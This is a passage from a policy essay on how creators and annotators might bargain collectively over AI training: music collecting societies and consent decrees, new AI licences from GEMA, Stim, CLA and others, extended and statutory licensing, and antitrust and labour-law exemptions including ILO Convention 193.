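A film producer needs a synchronisation licence to set a song to moving pictures. The 1950 amendment to ASCAP's decree barred the society from selling these licences, so the producer has to ask the publisher, who can refuse, name any price, or ask to see the scene first.

Songwriters can still refuse film and television uses partly because these deals are worth negotiating individually. Gervais and Finlay give a television series theme as an example of a high-value use that suits direct licensing. The director may also want one particular song, which makes it hard to replace. Pre-training is nearly the opposite, because it uses millions of works that each add very little. Even in film, the right to refuse only lets songwriters withhold consent for their own songs. It doesn't let them limit what the producer does, because the producer can finish the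 film with another song.

BMI's licence for political campaigns is unusual because it lets BMI remove a song when the writer objects. In 2020, BMI removed the Rolling Stones' songs from the Trump campaign's licence. It is debatable whether the consent decree allows this. The campaign could still play other people's songs.

Several large publishers tried to regain the right to refuse licenses to digital services. Between 2011 and 2013 they withdrew their digital rights from ASCAP and BMI, but let the societies keep licensing bars and ordinary radio. Pandora, an internet radio service, then had to negotiate directly with the publishers, some of which got higher rates than ASCAP's.

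In 2013 two federal judges ruled that the decrees did not permit such partial withdrawals. A publisher had to leave its songs available to every user who applied, or withdraw them completely. Judge Denise Cote, who set ASCAP's rate for Pandora the following year, found that Sony and Universal had used their market power to push up the price. Sony had also withheld the list of songs that Pandora would have needed in order to stop playing Sony's catalogue. Threatening to withhold work thus gave publishers some power even in music, but they had to leave the collective system to use it, and the courts blocked their partial withdrawals.

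Forming a new society is another way to avoid the decrees, which cover only ASCAP and BMI. The United States now has six performing rights societies, three of them founded since 2013, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ASCAP, BMI, GMR, and SESAC have their say*. The other four can negotiate without a rate court, although antitrust law still applies to them.

Many songs have several writers who belong to different societies, and a station generally needs a licence from each society to play them. In 2016 the U.S. Department of Justice interpreted the decrees as requiring "full-work" licences, which would let one society's licence cover the whole song, but the courts rejected this reading of BMI's decree. Requiring separate licences for one song creates the holdout problem described earlier. A committee that negotiates for television stations told the Copyright Office that when writers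 left older societies for a new one, stations had to buy another licence and paid more for the same coverage.

### Who gets the money, and who decides

Most members of a collecting society earn little. GEMA's full members, about one in twenty of the total, received more than 60 per cent of its payments to members around 2010. To become a full member, a composer must have belonged to GEMA for several years and earned about €30,000 from it over five of them. Full members can vote directly at the general assembly, while the others elect a few dozen delegates. At ASCAP, members whose songs earn more have more votes.

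Payments are likely to be somewhat concentrated when a society pays by use, because audiences listen to some songs far more than others. But small performers have a more specific complaint about how societies divide the fees from small venues. A trade body for independent venues told the Copyright Office that the performers themselves write 94 per cent of the songs played in small venues. If a society divides those venues' fees using radio data, it sends much of the money to writers whose songs nobody played there.

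None of the societies that responded accepted that their methods put lesser-known writers at a disadvantage. ASCAP argued that the fees from small bars don't justify the cost of monitoring them. Societies do let performers report their own set lists, and one independent songwriter said he was paid after submitting his. Some performers earn nothing because they never joined a society. The Copyright Office summarised these comments but did not decide who was right.

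Members also disagree with their societies about control. In 2024 several musicians, including Robert Fripp of King Crimson, sued PRS for Music, the main British society, over its terms for members who want to withdraw their live performance rights and license them directly.

BMI's songwriters have no vote. Broadcasters owned BMI until 2024, when they sold it to New Mountain Capital, a private equity firm. So an organisation can collect money for hundreds of thousands of creators without answering to them. If such an organisation licensed AI training, its members might have little say over which developers it dealt with, even if many of them cared more about limiting the use of their work than about a small annual payment.

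### Counting songs and counting texts

If a station plays one song twice and another once, a society can pay the first song's writer twice as much. The rule is crude, since a song that draws a large audience may be worth more to the station than one nobody notices, but everyone can understand and check it.

Smith argues that AI licensing could work in much the same way. She observes that developers' training sets already include a record of the works in them, and thinks societies should by default pay according to actual use. That would solve only part of the problem, because a society could use the record to confirm that a novel was in the training set, but not to measure how much worse the model would have been without it. The society would therefore face the same measurement problem as a data union.

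The choice of a simpler rule can greatly change how much each member gets. Suppose a society has $1 million to divide between 1,000 novels of 100,000 words each and 9,000 articles of 1,000 words each. If it pays by the word, the novelists get 92 per cent, or about $917 a book. If it pays by the work, they get 10 per cent, or $100 a book. Neither figure is a good measure of what the novels added to the model. The members would have to choose a rule by negotiation or by vote, and ASCAP's quarrels over ratings suggest that the choice could be contentious.

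Retrieval is much closer to radio than pre-training is. When a chatbot looks up an article to answer a question, the developer can record the request, and a collecting society could pay the rights holder for it. News publishers and other suppliers of new material could use such a system without first working out what every text contributed to pre-training.

Monitoring would still be harder than in music. An ASCAP employee can sit in a bar and listen, and anybody can record a radio station, but outsiders can't observe a training run. A society would have to rely on the developer's own records, and it would need to negotiate a licence that lets it inspect them.

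## Collective licences for AI training: terms, buyers and limits

Collecting societies have offered licences for generative AI since 2024. Stim, the Swedish music society, addresses the monitoring problem by requiring licensees to build tracking software into the training run. But there are few buyers, and no frontier developer is publicly known to have bought any of the five licences in the table.

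| Licence | What it covers | Who takes part | Price | Known buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA, Germany, 2024 | Songs, for training and output | GEMA's members | 30% of net income, with a minimum | None |
| Stim, Sweden, 2025 | Songs and some recordings | Songwriters and publishers who approve specific works | Fee plus revenue share, rates not public | Songfox |
| Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), UK, 2026 | Published text, for training and retrieval | Publishers who opt in, and authors through their own society | On enquiry | None |
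| Copyright Clearance Center, US | Published text, for several AI uses including training | Rightsholders who opt in | Not public | None |
| Internet Licensing Collective, US, 2026 | Web content in AI answers | More than 3,000 media brands, content owners and platforms | Share of revenue, rate not public | Yahoo |

### What each licence sells

GEMA's published price is the most ambitious. According to its *Two components*, a company that offers generative AI in Germany owes 30 per cent of the net income from its model, including subscription fees. Output for the German market triggers the fee, so a developer can't avoid it by training in a country with permissive law. A service that earns little still pays a minimum, which rises with how much output it generates. Anyone who later makes money from the generated songs, for example by using them as background music, pays at least as much as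 for songs written by people.

GEMA's 30 per cent fee is ambitious under Nash's model. If the two sides split the gains evenly and GEMA's members give up no other income, the society can expect that fee only if its refusal would cost the developer 60 per cent of its income. A loss that large is believable for a company that sells an AI songwriter, but not for a general chatbot, which people mostly use for other things. If societies for recordings, text and pictures also asked for 30 per cent, the four fees would total 120 per cent of the developer's income. GEMA's lawsuits against OpenAI and Suno could make refusal more expensive, but would hardly raise the loss to 60 per cent for a general chatbot.

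Stim launched its licence in September 2025 with a deliberately small catalogue. The first buyer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and AI-generated songs, according to CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*. Euronews (2025) reported that AI companies would pay a mix of fees and revenue shares, with some due upfront for training.

Another start-up, Sureel, supplies the tracking software. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* explains that the software measures during training how each work affects the model, then estimates what percentage of a generated song to credit to each work. Data unions have no such measurement. But Sureel's method is proprietary, so songwriters can't easily check the percentages. The software also has to run from the start of training, so the licence won't help musicians collect from Suno or Udio, two music generators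 trained without the software.

In Britain, the CLA planned to offer its licence to developers in the third quarter of 2025, according to STM Publishing News' *PLS and ALCS Agree to Development of Pioneering CLA Generative AI Licence*. Tobitt (2026) reported in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* that the scheme didn't open to publishers until March 2026, when the CLA was still in early talks with AI companies. More than 250 publishers have since joined, according to Books+Publishing's *More than 250 UK publishers opt in to collective AI licensing scheme*. The CLA also offers to indemnify buyers if a third party sues them over the licensed content, according to its *AI Training Licensing for Businesses*.

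The Copyright Clearance Center announced four AI licensing options in March 2026, which *CCC AI Licensing Suite* lists as internal reuse, external training, academic use and one-off transactions. The external training option would suit a developer, while internal reuse is for organisations that feed licensed articles into AI tools for their own staff.

The Internet Licensing Collective is a non-profit formerly called the RSL Collective. RSL stands for Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets websites publish their terms for AI companies in a form that software can read. The collective relaunched in November 2026 with Yahoo as its first customer (Schwartz, 2026, *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*). Yahoo pays a blanket fee for content in its AI search engine, Scout. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione,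 2026) reports that the collective divides the money by how much of a publisher's content an answer uses and whether the answer credits the publisher.

Yahoo was an unusually friendly first customer because it is a large publisher itself and had backed the RSL standard in 2025. It also doesn't develop frontier models. The deal shows that a company will pay for a collective licence for retrieval, but it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI or Google would pay for one for training.

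### The deals developers make directly

Frontier developers buy content, usually from one large owner at a time. The British Film Institute counted more than 79 licensing deals between March 2023 and February 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports a newer count of 99 by Rob Kelly, who tracks such deals. The two counts use different methods, so the difference between them doesn't measure how many deals companies signed in between. Kelly also finds that training is becoming less common in the agreements.

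Media companies keep signing AI deals. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported a multi-year agreement in late November, and *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) listed Reach and CNN in October as Google's latest partners for AI and news. Record companies are also signing deals with music generators. Universal Music announced agreements with Udio and Stability AI in the same week of October 2025 (Manatt, *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*).

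A CLA witness told a UK Parliament committee that direct deals tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers, and that many creators can't yet reach this market. Collective licences are supposed to help those creators, but direct deals weaken the collective. If half of the 100 contributors in the earlier example signed directly, the other half's fee would fall from 25 to 14.6. The British scheme allows its members to make direct deals. It might not have attracted many publishers without this permission, but the permission also lets developers buy the most valuable catalogues and ignore the rest.

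### Voluntary licences: authors decide, and coverage suffers

Under a voluntary licence, a society can license only the works whose owners have agreed. Stim asked songwriters and publishers individually before including their works in the first version of its licence. In May 2026 its members voted to create a separate category for AI rights. Stim (2026) says a member can approve particular songs, approve none and let the society keep monitoring her rights, or take her AI rights elsewhere. If she does nothing, Stim does not license her works for AI.

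Songwriters have a very strong right to consent, but this also means that Stim can't promise a developer its catalogue, which weakens its threat to withhold it. Elsewhere in Europe, Wolters Kluwer quotes an EU Council questionnaire's finding that licensing by collecting societies for AI training "remains rare". Some of the societies that replied were unsure who had the authority to opt out of training on an author's behalf.

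That uncertainty can leave authors unpaid, because the EU's text and data mining exception lets developers use an author's work for free unless someone has reserved the author's rights. GEMA's *Text and data mining* reserves the rights to the society's whole repertoire and requires broadcasters and online services that carry its songs to declare the reservation in machine-readable form.

Collecting societies can also claim too much by selling licences for uses that copyright exceptions already permit. A developer that knows the law won't buy them. Viveca Still (2026), in *Licensing works for AI*, asks whether Nordic societies sell such licences and whether EU rules on responsible licensing allow it.

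### Extended licences: silence becomes consent

Under an extended collective licence, a collecting society negotiates terms for its members, and the law applies them to other rightsholders in the same field unless they opt out. The Nordic countries developed the system for uses like broadcasting and educational photocopying. *ECL as a solution for training of AI* (2024) reports that few rightsholders there opt out.

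This could give societies much more bargaining power. In the earlier example, ten organised contributors out of 100 got 2.57. A society able to license all 100 could ask for up to 50, provided it was free to refuse and the developer could not practically sign up the other 90 itself. But an author who objects has to find out about the licence and opt out, and until she does, people she never elected decide on her behalf.

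Denmark has gone furthest with extended collective licensing. It opened its rules to text and data mining in 2023, and the Ministry of Culture must approve each agreement, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining* (Foged, 2026) reports that the ministry gave its first approval on 8 December 2025. That licence is for organisations' internal AI tools, so its buyers are customers of the AI industry. It gives Danish authors no say over how OpenAI or Google trains a model.

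In November 2024 Spain's government published a draft decree on extended collective licences for developers of generative AI, but withdrew it two months later after strong opposition from authors' organisations. The draft required developers to stop using a work within ten working days of its author opting out. As Wolters Kluwer points out, it didn't explain how they could do this with a model already on the market.

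A national licence also applies only in one country, while developers train models for use worldwide. National law can't override the EU's text and data mining exception, so within the EU an extended licence would matter only for works whose owners had reserved their rights. An author who objected to AI training would then have to opt out twice, once from the exception and once from the licence. Some collecting societies nevertheless favour extended licensing, which would expand their catalogues and increase their income.

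### Statutory licences: payment without a right to refuse

Under a statutory licence, the law permits training and entitles rightsholders to payment. An Indian government committee proposed one in December 2025. AI companies would pay royalties based on their revenue, and authors could not withhold their work.

The great advantage of this design for suppliers is that they don't need bargaining power. A poet who posts on a forum and a famous novelist could both get paid by a developer that would never have negotiated with either. But they lose the right to withhold consent, and with it their best chance of limiting how a model is used. Under a related design, mandatory collective management, an author can't refuse individually, but her collecting society can.

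Wolters Kluwer doubts that a useful statutory licence could satisfy the three-step test in the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. The test allows exceptions to copyright only in certain special cases, and only if they don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its author's interests. A licence limited to the copying done in training has the best chance of passing. But it wouldn't cover passages that a model memorises and repeats, so developers could pay for the licence and still be sued. Extending the licence to a model's output would solve that problem, but would also let the output compete with the original works.

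### What the European Parliament asked for

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution that favours voluntary licences. The committee text behind it, the *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), calls on the European Commission to help set up these licences sector by sector. It says developers must respect refusals, and it opposes a global licence for training in exchange for a flat-rate payment. It also proposes that the EU's intellectual property office support the licensing process and manage a list of opt-outs.

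Another of its proposals could help suppliers more than any of this. If a developer didn't fully disclose the protected works it had used, courts would presume that it had used the claimant's works unless it proved otherwise. Rightsholders would no longer need evidence from inside the company, so the threat to sue would give them more leverage in negotiations.

The resolution doesn't bind the Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation. By June 2026 the Commission was collecting evidence for its review of the copyright directive. NOPA (2026), a Norwegian association of composers and lyricists, responded by asking for a targeted revision "without undue delay" and a stronger role for collecting societies. The Commission is also exploring a central register of machine-readable opt-outs, according to Wolters Kluwer. A register would make it easier to opt out, but wouldn't oblige any developer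 to negotiate.

### What an author might earn

The simplest way to estimate an author's payment is to divide a licence pool by the number of works. Suppose a society deducts 10 per cent for its costs and splits the rest equally. The table uses two annual pools, one of $100 million and one of $3 billion. The larger pool is 15 per cent of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion a year.

| Works sharing the pool | Payment per work from $100 million | From $3 billion |
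|---|---|---|
| 482,000 (the books in the *Bartz* settlement) | $187 | $5,602 |
| 10.8 million (the works at issue in the OpenAI litigation) | $8.33 | $250 |
| 10 billion (web pages of 1,000 tokens in a 10-trillion-token dataset) | less than 1 cent | 27 cents |

A novelist could notice the difference in payment between these pools. Someone who had written 500 web pages would get about $4.50 a year from the smaller pool and $135 from the larger. Payments under a books-only licence look generous mostly because the licence excludes nearly all other contributors.

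The figure for the larger pool is also optimistic. Its 15 per cent is the low end of a range of 15 to 35 per cent estimated by Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, which Guaglione reported on the day the Internet Licensing Collective relaunched. If the gains were split evenly, getting 15 per cent would require a refusal that cost developers 30 per cent of their revenue. Nothing in Fan and colleagues' experiment suggests a loss that large.

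A collecting society may not split its revenue equally. CLA shares the revenue from its ordinary blanket licences among all the relevant rightsholders because it can't trace every extract people copy. The Internet Licensing Collective pays by use, so it will pay nothing for many pages.

Authors may also receive less than their works earn. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, describes research showing that licensing under the EU's opt-out pays rightsholders, who aren't necessarily the authors. If a publisher keeps half, the author receives $125 of the $250 in the table. The Amsterdam paper considers levies on AI and payment rights that authors would keep after selling their copyright.

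### Whether fees protect the richest developers

Some critics fear that licensing will entrench the leading companies. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, complain that firms with concentrated power are locking up data through exclusive agreements. Wolters Kluwer likewise warns of a two-tier market in which only well-funded developers can afford individual deals. If bargaining removed frontier developers' competitors, it could undermine the goal of checking those developers.

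The objection is strong against flat fees. A $50 million fee is 0.25 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 250 per cent for a start-up that earns $20 million. A 10 per cent revenue share would cost them $2 billion and $2 million respectively. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the Internet Licensing Collective, told Guaglione that the collective charges a higher percentage to licensees with higher revenue, which should make entry easier still for start-ups. Stim also takes a developer's size into account.

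Revenue shares don't help everybody. A free open model may generate a lot of output and earn nothing, so a minimum like GEMA's, which depends on the volume of output, could leave its developer with a large bill. A licence rate also can't undo the head start of companies that trained on the open web before anyone asked them to pay.

In *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, Kupferschmid (2026), who speaks for copyright owners, rejects the idea that licensing holds AI back. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that most data licences are non-exclusive, which at least eases the concern about exclusivity. The entrenchment objection therefore seems much weaker against collective licences with a sliding price, but right about large direct deals, which unfortunately are the kind frontier developers are signing.

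### Whether a society can face a frontier developer

Wolters Kluwer also argues that voluntary societies lack bargaining power because major AI companies can deal directly with the large content owners. Tom West, who runs Publishers' Licensing Services, the body leading the British scheme, gave Tobitt three reasons to expect big developers to sign anyway. He said that good content is getting harder to find because websites are blocking crawlers, and that lawsuits make a licence look quicker and easier than going to court. He also said developers are realising that they can't keep depriving the writers they rely on of income.

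The last reason is the least convincing because all developers would benefit if writers earned a living, so each has a motive to let the others pay. This is Olson's free-rider problem again. The legal argument is better, but the society's power then depends on how judges rule.

West's point about access is strongest for specialist material. He thinks the scheme can offer niche content that a developer would struggle to collect from many separate owners. Fan and colleagues' results for medical sites partly support him, so a society for medical or technical publishers might be the first to interest a frontier developer. By spring 2026, however, the British scheme had led to talks but no announced customer.

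### Limits on what a licensed model may do

Stim's licence does restrict use. According to Stim's *License for AI services*, the basic licence doesn't let others use the generated music in television, radio, films or large advertising campaigns without a separate agreement. The AI company must label the output as AI-generated and make sure it "doesn’t erode the royalty pool" from which human-made music is paid. It must also prohibit its users from doing anything with the music that its terms don't expressly allow.

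The CLA's separate workplace licence lets staff put licensed text into an AI tool's prompts only if neither the prompts nor the answers are used to train the model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use*. This can influence developers indirectly, since those that want to sell to these workplaces need a product that isn't trained on customers' prompts or answers.

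All these terms protect the market for the licensed works. Neither society has tried to stop a developer from building a surveillance tool or releasing a dangerous model, and it isn't obvious that their members would give up income to do so.

For anyone with wider aims, the most promising term in Stim's licence is that it covers the training of only one version of a model, so Songfox needs a new licence each time it retrains. If a frontier developer accepted the same term, Stim could renegotiate before each new model, though the developer could always leave the songs out of the next one.

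## When the law lets suppliers bargain together

Songwriters who want to renegotiate before each new model have to agree on what to ask for and whether to refuse a developer that won't pay. In most countries, competition law could treat that agreement as a cartel, even if each songwriter is poor and the developer is rich.

Labour law lets employees bargain together over their wages by forming a union and striking. Most data contributors and many annotators aren't employees of anyone in the AI supply chain, so they need an exemption from competition law to do the same.

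In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, which usually include boycotts by competing sellers. Victims can sue for three times their losses. Congress later exempted labour disputes in two laws. The Clayton Act of 1914 states that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce", and the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 protects people who jointly refuse to work.

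### The jockeys' strike

The most useful recent precedent comes from Puerto Rico's only racetrack, where horse owners hired jockeys one race at a time. Since 1989, the owners had paid them a fee of $20 per ride, about a fifth of the going rate on the mainland. In 2016, after talks failed, 37 jockeys refused to race for three days. The owners and the racetrack sued them under the Sherman Act. A trial judge decided that the jockeys were independent contractors, ordered them not to strike, and awarded the plaintiffs almost $1.2 million after tripling the damages.

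The Court of Appeals for the First Circuit reversed this decision in 2022, in *Confederación Hípica de Puerto Rico, Inc. v. Confederación de Jinetes Puertorriqueños, Inc*. It held that the exemption applies when a genuine labour organisation acts in a labour dispute, in its own interest, and without combining with outside groups such as businesses. The organisation doesn't have to be a recognised union, and a labour dispute can exist between people who aren't employer and employee.

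The court focused on whether the jockeys wanted pay for their labour or a price for goods. It contrasted them with fishermen who had tried to impose exclusive contracts on canneries. The Supreme Court denied the fishermen the exemption in 1942 because they were selling fish rather than their labour.

The Supreme Court declined to review the jockeys' case, so the ruling binds federal courts only in Puerto Rico and four New England states. It also gives contractors less protection than a union normally has. *Avenues for Gig Worker Collective Action After Jinetes* explains that independent contractors have no right to strike or bargain under the National Labor Relations Act, the main American labour statute. A company that can't sue them for striking can still refuse to negotiate, and can usually stop giving them work.

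### An illustrator, an annotator and a group of news sites

Freelance illustrators who agree to turn down new commissions below a certain rate are seeking pay for their work, so a court that followed the jockeys' case might well exempt them. If they jointly refuse to license their existing drawings for AI training, they look more like the fishermen, because the developer would be buying rights to finished pictures. In *Ring v. Spina* (1945), an appeal court in New York refused to apply the exemption to the Dramatists' Guild, whose members licensed plays on common minimum terms.

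The illustrators could still form a collecting society. In *BMI v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a blanket licence isn't automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because no single member could license all the members' work. Courts instead weigh the licence's benefits against its harm to competition, and the society has a better case if members can still license their own work directly. But that freedom would weaken the society's bargaining power, as it does in other voluntary licensing schemes.

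A contract annotator is much more like a jockey. A vendor hires her by the task and pays for her time and judgment. But if she sells a set of test questions she wrote last year, she is arguably selling goods, even though the work was the same.

Annotators employed by a vendor have the ordinary right to join a union, and the vendor must bargain with it. But American law forbids secondary boycotts, in which a union strikes to influence a company other than its members' own employer. According to the First Circuit, a union breaks this rule if it demands something its members' "immediate employer is not in a position to award". If a vendor's employees struck to make OpenAI promise not to release a surveillance tool, their union would probably break the rule, because the vendor can't make that promise.

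Annotators take less antitrust risk when they bargain over which work they accept than when they bargain over what the developer releases. They could, for example, ask the vendor to let them decline work on surveillance tools, since the vendor assigns the work. They wouldn't lose the antitrust exemption for having a political motive, as long as the core of the dispute was between workers and their employer.

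News sites have the weakest position of the three because they are businesses selling articles. Each can block a crawler on its own, and many have. If 50 of them agree to block OpenAI until it pays a certain price, that is the kind of boycott the Sherman Act usually forbids. Licensing through a body like the Internet Licensing Collective is safer if every site stays free to make its own deals.

### Proposals for an American exemption

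Vincent and colleagues think legal concerns may be the most basic obstacle to their plan. They want the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department to create a safe harbour through guidance or rules.

Guidance would help, but an agency can mostly promise only what it will do itself. An AI developer could still sue a data union, as the horse owners and the racetrack sued the jockeys. A new administration could also withdraw the guidance, so a statute would protect producers much better.

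In a footnote, Vincent and colleagues accept that collective action could create "labor cartel" conditions, which would also be bad for markets, but they don't propose a way to prevent them. The risk deserves more attention, because a group large enough to make OpenAI change its plans could also overcharge a start-up.

The most specific proposal in Congress is the *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026*, which Representative Deborah Ross introduced in the House in June. It would let musicians and songwriters negotiate together with large streaming platforms or with any company that develops or deploys generative AI. They could also jointly refuse to license their music, the threat that carries the most risk under antitrust law. To qualify, they must own copyrights and either have earned less than $1 million from licensing them in the previous year or count as a small business.

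One of the bill's conditions is that the negotiations "are not limited to price". To keep the bill's protection, a group would have to seek something besides money, such as notice or limits on use. No other proposal here gives suppliers a legal reason to ask for more than payment.

The bill's drafting needs work. Two other conditions mention only streaming platforms. One of them rules out negotiations that involve anyone except a platform and the musicians so, read literally, it would deny the bill's protection to a musician who bargained with Anthropic. Both conditions also refer to an "Independent Music Creator Owner", but the defined term is "Individual Music Creator Owner". A court might overlook these errors, but a musician facing triple damages would want Congress to fix them before bargaining.

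The bill's limited coverage is a larger problem. It excludes record companies and publishers that are too big to qualify, and musicians who have signed away their copyrights. Ross and her co-sponsors note in the bill's findings that losing a single artist's work doesn't threaten a platform. Losing all the small artists would hurt more, but a developer could still license the major companies' catalogues. The bill will also lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

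The Trump administration also supports a narrow exemption. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, recommends that Congress consider letting rights holders "collectively negotiate compensation from AI providers" without antitrust liability, but says the legislation should not address when or whether a licence is required. The law firm Baker Botts, in *White House Publishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, says that without a new law, such negotiation could raise antitrust concerns.

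The same document states the administration's view that training on copyrighted material is lawful, but leaves the question to the courts. If the courts agree, an exemption would let rights holders bargain together over permission that developers don't need. The recommendation also mentions only compensation, so an exemption that followed it closely might not protect a group that demanded limits on use.

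Congress has not acted on the recommendation. A bipartisan House bill on AI left out data scraping and copyright. *A view from DC*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, called this a major omission. In late November, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reported that federal AI policy on copyright was still unclear, but that the next Congress might take it up.

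News publishers have been asking for an exemption for years. In 2023, a Senate committee approved a bill, *To provide a temporary safe harbor for publishers of online content*, that would have let them negotiate jointly with dominant platforms, but it never became law. California considered two bills with similar aims. According to *Is the JCPA Coming Back?* by Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that opposes the federal bill, Governor Gavin Newsom shelved both and announced a voluntary fund with money from Google and the state.

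### Bargaining under a state's supervision

American states can sometimes authorise conduct that the Sherman Act would otherwise forbid. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a Californian programme that let raisin growers limit sales to keep prices up, because the state had imposed it. For private groups to share this immunity, a state must clearly intend to replace competition and must actively supervise the result. Vincent and colleagues mention this immunity as a possible way for information producers to bargain together.

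Ride-hail drivers have already used this immunity from antitrust law. Seattle gave drivers bargaining rights in 2015, but a federal appeal court ruled three years later that the scheme didn't qualify for immunity, partly because the state wasn't supervising it. Massachusetts voters approved a law in November 2024 that avoids this problem by requiring a state official to approve any agreement. Under that law, an organisation with the support of a quarter of active drivers can represent all the drivers in the state, and the companies must negotiate with it. California passed a similar law in 2025, with a threshold of 30 per cent. Drivers remain independent contractors under both laws.

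The threshold would be the most attractive feature for annotators. In the earlier model, 25 of 100 contributors bargaining only for themselves would get a fee of about 6.7, while a group representing all 100 would get 50. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of these laws, because the group in the model can withhold everyone's work, whereas drivers who can't reach a deal go to an arbitrator.

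A state would find annotators much harder to organise this way. A ride in Boston takes place in Massachusetts, but an annotator in Boston may compete for the same task with someone in Nairobi, and the vendor can move the work to Nairobi if the state makes local labour expensive. A law that allowed bargaining over training itself could also meet federal opposition, because the White House wants Congress to bar states from regulating AI development.

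### Europe's rules for the self-employed

EU competition law has the same basic prohibition, but in September 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines relaxing it for the solo self-employed, people who have no employment contract and rely mainly on their own labour. The Commission regards some of their collective agreements on working conditions as outside the prohibition, including agreements by people who work through digital labour platforms, who work alongside a company's employees and do the same work, or who earn at least half their work income from one customer.

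The Commission also promised not to act against other solo self-employed people who bargain with a much stronger company. A company counts as much stronger if it has annual turnover above €2 million or at least ten staff, so every frontier developer qualifies. Even a joint refusal to work can be acceptable if the group can show that the refusal is necessary and proportionate for reaching an agreement.

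An annotator on a platform is better off under these guidelines than in most of the United States. So is an illustrator, because the Commission also said it would not act against authors who bargain collectively for fair pay under the 2019 copyright directive. That helps her when a company needs a contract with her, but it does little against a developer that doesn't need one because it relies on the text and data mining exception. Neither relaxation is meant for a group of newspaper companies. The guidelines don't bind national courts or require anyone to negotiate.

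The EU's Platform Work Directive instead turns some contractors into employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls a person's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees can join a union and bargain without worrying about competition law. The directive also requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact each other, which could matter a lot to annotators who have never met a colleague.

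It covers online work only if the person does the work in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. An annotator in Kenya or the Philippines is therefore not covered, even when the finished model is sold in the EU.

### Convention 193

A new treaty could reach those annotators. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and workers jointly set labour standards, adopted Convention 193 on decent work in the platform economy. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the United States and New Zealand were among those voting against, and that the UK abstained.

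The Convention applies to the self-employed and covers online work, which Human Rights Watch takes to include data labelling and content moderation. De Stefano (2026), a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, goes through it article by article in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*. Article 3 requires each country to "respect, promote and realize" fundamental rights at work in the platform economy, including freedom of association and "the effective recognition of the right to collective bargaining". In his reading, workers keep these rights however their contracts classify them.

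This conflicts with any competition law that treats self-employed annotators as a cartel. A country that ratified the Convention would have to let them bargain, though Article 3 doesn't specify how or with whom. The Convention binds countries and, through them, platforms, which it defines as businesses that use automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work. That definition seems to fit vendors like Mercor. A developer that only buys the finished labels is the platform's customer, so annotators would still be bargaining with the vendor.

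Other articles of the Convention would make organising easier. Platforms must tell workers and their representatives about automated systems that monitor workers or make decisions about their work. De Stefano argues that the data protection rules would stop a platform from using workers' data to identify union organisers. He also connects the article on responsible use of automated systems to bargaining over pay, ratings and discipline. However, these are the systems that manage annotators, not the models that annotators help to train.

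Under the Convention, the law of the country where people work should "preferably" govern their terms. Without this rule, a vendor could write a contract that requires a Kenyan annotator to go to court in California over $40 of unpaid work. Because "preferably" is weak, De Stefano has to combine the rule with a separate guarantee of access to remedies to get a firm protection.

The Convention binds only the countries that ratify it, according to Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions. Governments have 12 to 18 months to decide, according to Dragstra (2026), in *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide*. Unions in Mauritius met their labour minister in September to press for ratification, as the construction workers' federation BWI reported in *Mauritius*. The United States looks very unlikely to ratify after the vote in Geneva. Ratification may matter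 most for annotators in the countries where they live, but a government that wants to attract vendors has a reason to hesitate.

### When a regulator makes the buyer negotiate

The rules described so far only permit suppliers to bargain, except for the two drivers' laws and employers' ordinary duty to bargain with unions. Several countries have gone further for news publishers by pressing large platforms to reach a deal with them.

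Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, passed in 2021, lets a minister designate a platform, which must then negotiate with news businesses. The businesses may bargain as a group. If talks fail, each side makes a final offer and an arbitrator normally has to pick one of them. Suppose the news businesses think 20 is fair and the platform thinks 10. If the businesses ask for 40 and the platform offers 12, the arbitrator will probably pick 12, so both sides have a reason to make moderate offers. A designated platform must also give notice of algorithm changes that would significantly affect news traffic.

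No minister has ever designated a platform. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, until the government softened the bill. Google and Meta then signed more than 30 deals to avoid designation. The threat brought in a lot of money for a while, but in 2024 Meta announced that it wouldn't renew its deals. In response, the government proposed a charge that platforms could reduce by paying publishers.

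Canada passed a similar law in June 2023. Google eventually agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 instead of paying. Early figures from companies that track web traffic showed no noticeable fall in Canadians' use of Facebook.

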